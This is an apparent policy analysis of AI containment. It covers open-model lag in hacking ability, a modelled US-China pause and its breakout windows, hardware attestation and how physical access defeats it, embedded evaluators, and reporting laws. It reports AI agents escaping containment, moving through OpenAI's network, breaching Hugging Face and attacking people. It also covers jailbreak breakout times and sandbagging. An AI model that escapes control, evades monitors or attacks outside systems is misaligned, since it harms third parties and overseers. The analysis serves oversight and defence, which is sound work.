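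The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how the model will do on unfamiliar work.

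Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models varied most after Kimi K3's release in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind and guessed six. On hacking, the evidence favours the longer estimate. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest closed models. In one simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

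But K3 did finish the attack at least once, according to that headline. Claude Mythos Preview first completed one of AISI's networks in April, so the lag is only three or four months if one success is enough, and longer if the attack has to work reliably. An attacker who can try many companies may need only occasional success, so defenders have to worry about each attempt.

Restrictions on closed models can also distort comparisons with open models. Mozilla notes that the index it uses scores Claude Fable 5 as customers receive it, with a weaker model answering blocked requests. On that index, an open model was only two points behind. Fable 5 has more latent capability than its score suggests, so an open model could match the product and still be less capable than the unrestricted model.

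Filters on hosted models may also slow the spread of dangerous skills, because competitors can't train on hacking answers that a filter blocks. Some developers train their models partly on the outputs of stronger closed models, and The Decoder suggests that this may explain why K3 is relatively bad at writing exploits. That would fit the finding by Lee and colleagues that distillation doesn't transfer capabilities the original model doesn't display. The effect has limits, since Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains to its own post-training.

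If open models stay four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, they will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. With a ten-month lag, they would match it in July 2027. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps closed models have made since April 2026. Defenders should still plan for the early date, because preparing too early would do them much less harm than preparing too late.

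They should also expect the capability to be cheaper by then. One long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

A developer deciding whether to publish weights can point out that similar models are already available, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in biology. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but every developer can use it in turn. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to a high or critical level of risk. A regulator therefore needs a fixed limit on capability as well as a comparison with what is already available.

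## A proposed pause between rival states: how the response window shrinks

A developer that holds back a model gains only as much time as its rivals need to catch up. A government that holds back its whole AI industry has the same problem, which proposals for a joint pause try to solve by having rival states stop together. Each side then has to worry about how long the other would need to get ahead by secretly breaking the pause, and whether anyone would notice in time.

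In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a verified pause between two countries. Gan finds that the time to respond to a breach shrinks even while both countries comply, because their computing power keeps growing.

### Plan A

Gan offers the model as a test of Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), AI development that could otherwise take a single year would take perhaps a decade under the plan. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

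The two countries don't trust each other, so the deal depends on tracking AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, explains that only a few companies can design or make these chips. Most existing chips are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and inspectors could trace the rest through customer records. Each country would then move its chips to licensed data centres that the other could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

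Companies would also have to publish their algorithms, but not their weights. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the plan's reasons for keeping weights closed, which are that secret projects could use them and anyone could remove the models' refusals. The plan stops short of a permanent halt because its writers expect any treaty to collapse eventually, as the START nuclear treaties did after about thirty years. They would rather use the time before then to have expert-level AI work on making its successors safe.

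### How a follower catches up

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from or copying the leader:

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γ_B·t) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

The left side is the follower's monthly progress. The first term on the right is its own research and the second is diffusion.

- F is the leader's capability, on a scale from 0 (AI can automate machine learning engineering) to 1 (AI surpasses human scientists in every field).
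- F_B is the follower's capability on the same scale.
- t is the number of months since the start.
- a_B is the speed of the follower's own research at the start, for a country whose AI is at 0 on the scale.
- γ_B is the rate at which the follower's research capacity grows.
- φ(F_B)/φ(0) is how much the follower's current AI speeds up research, compared with AI at 0. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
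- δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, which Gan sets at 10.6%.

The "max" makes diffusion stop when the follower draws level, since there is then nothing left to copy.

Gan freezes the leader at 0 and starts the follower six months behind. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. As the gap narrows there is less to copy, so the follower slows down and has to rely on its own research. It therefore needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

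Those 12 months are the catch-up time, which is how long a follower that broke the pause would need to reach the leader's frozen level. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. If catching up counts as breakout, the containment margin is the response window minus the detection time.

### Why the window shrinks during compliance

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A country that broke the pause after two years would therefore have 16 times the original computing power and do research four times as fast. Its catch-up time would only halve, because in the model the extra chips do not speed up diffusion.

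| Months of compliance | Response window, if restarting is instant | Average time for monitoring to find a breach, if it is to deter cheating | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | No |

Suppose inspectors take ten months to discover a breach. If the breach began at the start of the pause, the leader would still have two months to spare when it was discovered, but if it began after a year of compliance, the follower would have overtaken the leader about six weeks before the discovery. A treaty with a fixed detection target could therefore become unsafe on a predictable date. Gan suggests either scheduling an earlier restart or tightening the target over time, much as the IAEA sets shorter timeliness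 goals for material closer to use in a bomb.

### When both countries would sign and comply

The third column of the table comes from a simple game. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other finds out too late. Compared with cooperating, a country gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if the other country catches it in time and restarts.

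Deterrence works only if cheating is not worth the risk. With these payoffs, that requires about a 32% chance of detection within the response window (0.7 ÷ 2.2). When the window shrinks, inspectors have fewer months to reach the same 32%, so the countries need more intensive monitoring.

The participation condition is that monitoring must not cost more than the agreement is worth. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring at that cost would find a breach after 18 months on average. Such monitoring needs 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of detection, and the response window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring required.

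Deterring a breach takes much less monitoring than detecting one in time. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that is enough to deter cheating would take 31 months on average to find a breach, while catching up takes only 12. The average containment margin is therefore about −19 months, and a country that did cheat would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what either country would accept. The agreement might hold between governments that weigh gains and losses as the model assumes, but it offers little protection against a leader who is willing to gamble.

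Gan also calculated how various changes would affect the last month at which cooperation holds:

| Change | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
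| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is six months behind | Never holds |
| Rivals are equal, and a breach is decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress | 12.4 |

Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months, so plans for a quick restart could be as valuable as better inspection. Shared safety research makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more reason to keep the agreement and pay for monitoring, but it does not slow a country that cheats. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

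### How much depends on the inputs

The equation implies a shrinking window whenever research capacity keeps growing, but the dates depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, close to how far open models lag behind closed ones, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan says no evidence guides the figures for how much countries value survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption.

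The results depend heavily on some of these choices, such as the assumed risks of catastrophe. The game uses fairly mild ones, including 40% if both countries race. When Gan used the scenario's figure of 80% instead, a race at first looked so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breach. The threat to restart became believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research had made a race less dangerous, and cooperation then held only until month 10.4.

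Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. In the model's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader. But a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause and then restarts still reaches the end of the scale first. A breach therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful, for example in a military crisis.

Slower automation of research makes little difference. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to get from 0 to 1 at full speed, the date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1, partly because Gan refits the model so that catching up still takes 12 months at the start. A stronger effect of computing power on research speed would matter more. In Gan's model, ten times the computing power speeds up research about 3.2 times, but Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate of about five times.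 With the larger effect, the window would shrink faster.

The response window is shorter when the rivals are more alike. A follower with the leader's computing power would make up a six-month gap in 4.4 months, because its own research does not slow as the gap closes. If the two countries are also equal in capability, either one gets ahead as soon as it cheats, so the response window is zero unless the cheater needs a long lead before its advantage is decisive. Plan A would make the two countries more alike. Forethought points out that the plan would let China nearly catch up in computing power and would make everyone's algorithms public.

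Gan's dates don't directly show whether Plan A's five-year pause would last. The plan expects computing power to grow much more slowly after 2034, doubling about every 18 months. Using that rate in Gan's equation moves the end of cooperation to roughly four to five and a half years, depending on how the other numbers are refitted. But Plan A pauses near the top of the capability scale, where research in the model runs ten times as fast as at the bottom, and that could shorten the window again.

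The model also assumes that a cheating follower can run its entire programme in secret, which Plan A's inspectors should prevent. If the follower could use only the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors had missed, catching up would take about two years in Gan's equation, assuming that diffusion continued as before. It would probably take longer, since copying a leader's methods also takes computing power. The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade is for the harder goal of going well beyond the paused frontier.

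### Removing computing power or deleting models

If growing computing power shrinks the window, the obvious remedy is to freeze computing power. Setting its growth to zero in Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months that stays constant throughout the pause. With the baseline costs and payoffs, cooperation could then last indefinitely.

Plan A would instead let computing power keep growing. It argues that extra computing power makes it easier to build capable AI that people can still understand and control. Forethought estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, an advance to superintelligence that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The AI Futures Project accepts that unused computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff once an agreement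 ends.

The proposal relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where the rival country or its allies could attack them. Chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival. A country that broke the deal would lose most of its computing power and have to rebuild.

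Forethought doubts that this would work, even with perfect monitoring. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy the American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. Because each country would keep some chips in storage, the exchange would leave China with about a tenth of America's computing power, down from about half. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then severely damage both economies.

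Forethought prefers to halt the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. A country can add chips later if this approach proves too risky, but would find it very hard to destroy chips it already depends on. The drawback is that better software, unlike a data centre, can leak to secret projects. The AI Futures Project says in *additional research for plan a* that a version of its plan that limits computing power might be easier to enforce.

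Other proposals would reduce existing computing power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the question of how much breakout time governments could gain by dismantling data centres, chips or chip factories, or by deleting advanced models and going back to weaker ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that destroying chips would lengthen breakout time, but that it is not clear this justifies shutting down all AI chips, since inspectors can track them and check what they are doing.

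Removing declared chips also makes hidden ones more important. If inspectors have found 98.5% of the world's chips and governments destroy 90% of those, hidden chips rise from 1.5% of the total to about 13% of the chips that remain. The hidden project is no faster, but everyone else has fewer chips to respond with. Deep cuts therefore need a more complete inventory than a freeze does.

Deleting a model's weights is harder to verify than destroying chips, because a copy may survive elsewhere. A few storage drives holding a model are also much easier to hide than a data centre.

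Even complete deletion gains less time if computing power keeps growing. Suppose that retraining a deleted model would take 100 days with today's chips. If computing power doubles every six months and training can use all of it, the same job would take about six days after two years. Deletion is therefore most useful when governments also limit the chips that could recreate the model.

### The same effect on a single restricted agent

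A single agent's containment margin can likewise shrink without anyone breaking a rule. The agent's weights, permissions and safeguards may stay the same while attackers get more computing power and better tools for finding jailbreaks.

Suppose an automated search needs 12 days to find a universal jailbreak, and the developer needs five days to detect the search and block it. The margin is seven days. If the attackers' search speed doubles every six months, the search takes three days a year later, and the margin is −2 days. An audit that checked only whether the restrictions were still in place would find nothing wrong. The developer would have to repeat the attack with current tools and speed up detection and response as breakout time falls.

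## Outside evaluators and reporting laws: checking that restrictions hold

An outsider who wants to rely on a restriction has to check that it is still on, then test whether it still works against current attacks. Usually even the first check is impossible, because a customer of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 sees only the model's answers, and a regulator usually has little more than the developer's own description of the system.

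### What an outsider would have to check

| Fact to check | Possible evidence | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is running | A digital fingerprint of the weights on each server | Models on servers the developer has not listed |
| Which safeguards are on | Settings, and test requests that a classifier should block | Changes made after the check |
| Who has exemptions | A list of accounts and staff with wider permissions | Someone using a shared or stolen account |
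| Where the weights are | Storage records and custody of encryption keys | A copy that nobody declared |
| Whether the logs are complete | Comparison with network traffic or electricity use | An attack too small to stand out |

A developer may get some of these facts wrong without intending to deceive. In July, for example, OpenAI overlooked a running copy of its own research model.

Exemptions are easy to overlook, and a few can matter as much as the general rule. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 servers and an inspector tests 300 at random. If 1% of the servers lack a classifier, the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one server lacks it, the chance is 3%. One server could be enough for an attacker, since an intrusion like the one into Zero Energy takes little computing power. Inspectors therefore need to check every server, which they can do only with automation.

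### Proof from the hardware

Remote attestation lets a processor produce signed evidence of what software a server is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does. An inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint, so the developer can't reuse an old answer. The inspector verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software they have already examined. If that software loads only one set of weights and sends every request through a classifier, a valid signature and a matching fingerprint are evidence that the server is running that model with the classifier in place.

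Much of the technology already exists. Nvidia has offered attestation on its data-centre AI chips since the H100. Apple's devices send some private AI requests only to servers whose software fingerprints appear in a public log. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks inside protected hardware, so an auditor can test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions.

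The main weakness of attestation is physical access. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys, forged Intel attestations and showed that the same access could undermine attestation for Nvidia's chips. Chip makers designed attestation mainly to resist software attacks, but the developer under inspection, or its cloud provider, controls the building that houses the servers. Inspectors would therefore also need seals and cameras, like those the IAEA uses.

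Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip, but they are slow. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) showed how a developer could prove that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one proof took up to 15 minutes. That might be fast enough for an occasional audit, but not for an agent that calls its model hundreds of times an hour.

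Attestation also covers only the servers that inspectors know about. Similarly, if each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, inspectors can detect that an entry was deleted, but not that an event was never logged. For now, the evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI depend on documents, tests and interviews.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto METR's reports.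 It can remove information only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

These terms differ greatly from earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact any part of the review, though it did neither. According to Reuters' sources, both leading companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies feared embedded reviewers could take secrets to rivals. Anthropic still has the right to approve reports from evaluators new to its work.

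Outside reviewers with less access had already found mistakes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence about the model.

Deeper access let METR compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. This is consistent with the public version, but its readers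 could easily have thought the factor was lower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

To answer that one question, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to roughly 140 person-days, about a fifth of what Japan's national inspectors spent in 2025 on three reprocessing facilities that separated no plutonium. Six people working full time would provide perhaps 1,300 person-days a year, which is much closer to a serious inspection programme.

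METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. When a House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

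For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October. A report under the October terms would be a fairer test of those terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Still, some tension between access and publication is probably unavoidable, because as evaluators see more sensitive evidence, they will often be able to publish a smaller share of it.

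### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies models' behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. The terms are narrower than those of Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
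|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A few models, including at least one internal-only model, and selected alignment tests |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
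| Other limits on publication | METR cannot reveal redacted details | Claims from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing about internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also discloses the pilot's terms and warns that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

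The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap. The research model behind the July intrusion was internal-only, so Transluce could not have told the public about anything it found in that model. Transluce's complete findings do go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body separate from the company's managers would know.

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks it falls short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-like access.

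Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint to NPR, saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to messages matters for judging response time, because an evaluator trying to learn why on-call staff let the June run continue would want to read what they wrote to each other that night.

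The published scopes also leave out much of what an outsider would need to know about a restricted agent. They concentrate on alignment, training and monitoring, and none includes a count of the accounts with exemptions or a search for undeclared copies of the weights. METR's monitoring test is the most relevant to the containment margin because it could produce an outside estimate of how often OpenAI would miss a breakout.

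### The EU's safety margin and the American laws

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks them to define levels of risk and to leave a "safety margin" when deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the sources of risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
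- weaknesses in the assessment, such as "under-elicitation of model capabilities", or a poor record of earlier assessments
- the chance that someone circumvents, disables or subverts the safeguards.

Anthropic uses the same term for the harmless requests that its filters deliberately block. In the EU's Code, the margin is the gap between the estimated risk and the highest acceptable risk, and the Code does not specify how large it must be.

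A developer could apply the idea to time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers need 40 hours to break a filter, and that detection and response take 24. The containment margin appears to be 16 hours. If the developer halves the breakout time because real attackers may be better than its testers, and halves it again because attack tools will improve before the next review, the breakout time falls to 10 hours and the margin to −14 hours. The Code's wording gives a regulator good grounds to ask for a calculation like this.

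California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a thief could hold an unrestricted copy of a dangerous model for months before the law required a report. The EU Code covers this case better because it treats theft of weights as a serious security breach to be reported within five days.

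New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Models can change between annual audits. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by November. An annual auditor would therefore have to examine how the company approves each change, as well as the model in use at the time of the audit.

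Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals that were pending in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

- **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan): sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff): requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
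- **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft): places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A requirement for approval before release would not, by itself, have covered the research model involved in the July intrusion, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the intrusion if they'd had access to the tests and somebody had told them about the alerts.

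### What a report can do for the margin

The reporting deadlines are long compared with the breakout times that testers have measured. AISI took six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, while New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days. These periods begin only when the developer discovers or confirms the incident, so the time taken to detect it adds to the delay.

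The table shows how much that adds by applying the deadlines to the July intrusion. It counts each deadline from OpenAI's alert on 19 July and assumes that the incident was reportable, which is doubtful under California's definition.

| Rule | Deadline | Latest date for a report | Time since the first breach of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (not yet in force) | 72 hours | 22 July | 11.3 days |
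| EU Code, serious security breach | 5 days | 24 July | 13.3 days |
| California | 15 days | 3 August | 23.3 days |

Hugging Face had cut the agents off on 13 July, so even the earliest of these reports would have come about nine days too late to help it stop the attack. A prompt report can still help other people respond. For example, a victim can learn from it which passwords to replace, and a cloud provider can learn which accounts to close. It can't shorten the developer's own detection time, because the developer writes it after detection, and the developer can shut down a run without filing one first.

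Reports can also help developers detect later incidents sooner. Anthropic found its own misconfigured tests after OpenAI's incident prompted it to look. Reports of near misses are the most useful for this. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders saw that agents were using a shared service to move through its network. If the law had required OpenAI to report that escape within 72 hours, a regulator would have known by 30 June, more than a week before the agents got out again. Under a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, a day after the agents breached Hugging Face. A 72-hour rule could have turned a negative containment margin into a positive one, but only if it covered escapes that had not yet hurt anyone and the regulator had acted on the report.

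Publishing such reports immediately could give other attackers a working jailbreak, so the first report should go confidentially to people who can act on it. Other developers still need the technical details quickly. California's planned annual summaries of anonymised incidents may help researchers see trends, but they will come too late to stop others from using the same method.

### Whether inspection should be compulsory

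Both companies invited their evaluators and could presumably stop inviting them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't dismiss them. Iran's suspension of IAEA inspections shows that a legal duty may not be enough to bind a state, but a company subject to a government's laws would find it much harder to refuse.

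Compulsory inspection could also ease the problem of redaction, because a regulator bound by secrecy could read the evidence that Anthropic withheld from Parliament and keep it from competitors. Inspectors would also see models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

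Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, since nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. If a law required inspectors to certify that a model wouldn't do this, they could issue confident certificates based on weak tests. Cotra would rather have companies publish their evidence so that others can examine it.

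More inspectors also create new risks, because they would hold sensitive information and perhaps credentials that a thief could steal. AISI was itself an outside evaluator when its agents attacked real people in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new practices for third-party evaluators alongside changes to the company's own containment and monitoring. Any law that requires outsiders to test unrestricted models should hold the testers' laboratories to the same security rules as the developer's. It should also limit what officials can demand and make them publish their reasons where they can. Outsiders had little chance to judge whether the government acted sensibly in its June order against Fable 5, because the order was not published.

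Cotra's objection is strong against compulsory judgements about alignment but much weaker against checks of plain facts. Inspectors can find out which model a server is running, whether its classifier is on, or how many accounts are exempt without a mature science. Governments could reasonably require those checks now and leave certifying a model's trustworthiness until the tests are better.

Inspectors would also need a way to get a dangerous run stopped. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but that could be far too slow when agents can reach an outside company's systems in a day or two. OpenAI's staff already pause a run if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. A law could give inspectors the right to trigger the same rule, and the developer could restart the run once it had explained in writing why the alarm was false.

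## Safety-case templates applied to a capability already shown

Inspectors can confirm that a classifier is running, but someone still has to argue that it is enough. Developers can start from two published templates. They can use the inability template to argue that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and the safeguards template to argue that people cannot use a skill the model has. A successful demonstration of the skill refutes the main claim of the inability template and, less obviously, weakens several claims in the safeguards template.

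### The inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts from the claim that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides this into the claim that the system would not help attackers carry out known kinds of attack, even without safeguards, and the claim that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

To support the claim about known attacks, the developer chooses risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technical person with no security training might use the system to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then picks proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, and sets the pass mark at the level of a more skilled attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". If the untrained person cannot reach that mark with the system's help, the claim holds for that risk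 model.

Goemans and colleagues focus on the easiest dangerous scenarios, since a system that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones. Once a system has succeeded at a hard task, the same reasoning counts against the developer, because the system can probably help with easier ones too. For example, if an agent can break into a hardened network unaided, an untrained person may need to do little more than type the instruction.

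The claim about new kinds of attack rests on three procedures: monitoring for new attacks, revising the safety case when one appears, and taking the system offline in an emergency. It cannot rest on tests, because nobody can list attacks that do not exist yet. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the developer one day to detect a new attack, five days to revise the case and one day to take the system offline, for a total of seven days.

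| Claim in the inability template | After the demonstration |
|---|---|
| The system gives no help with known attacks, even without safeguards | Fails |
| The risk models cover the easiest dangerous scenarios | Survives as a list of what the safeguards must block |
| The proxy tasks and pass marks reflect real attacks | Needs checking, especially if the agent failed these tasks but broke into the network |
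| Testers got the system's best performance, and it did not sandbag | Not needed to prove the skill, but still needed for any claim about its limits |
| The system poses no risk of new kinds of attack | Weaker, especially if the agent did original research during the test |
| The developer can detect, revise and shut down in time | Survives, but seven days is too long |

The five days for revision make sense only while the developer has good reason to think the system is harmless. Once the system has shown a dangerous skill, the developer should restrict it first and revise the case afterwards, which cuts the limit from seven days to two. Even two days may be too long, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to break into Zero Energy. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could outpace monitoring and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a product down.

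### The safeguards template

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* assumes that tests have already shown the unprotected model to be dangerous. OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra is of the same general kind. The template has three main claims:

- The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known path to harm.
- While the safeguards and procedures are in place, the risk on that path stays below a set limit.
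- The safeguards will stay in place.

A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a serious attempt takes more than two weeks. To estimate the risk, a red team records how long it takes to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer then uses that time to delay the novice's progress:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the novice needs answered, Q is how many a novice would make per day with no safeguards, and E(r) is the number of days spent getting r requests past the safeguards. Each p is the chance of success after that much time. A novice who needs 100 answers and would make five requests a day needs 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success only on day 50, and many novices would have given up by then.

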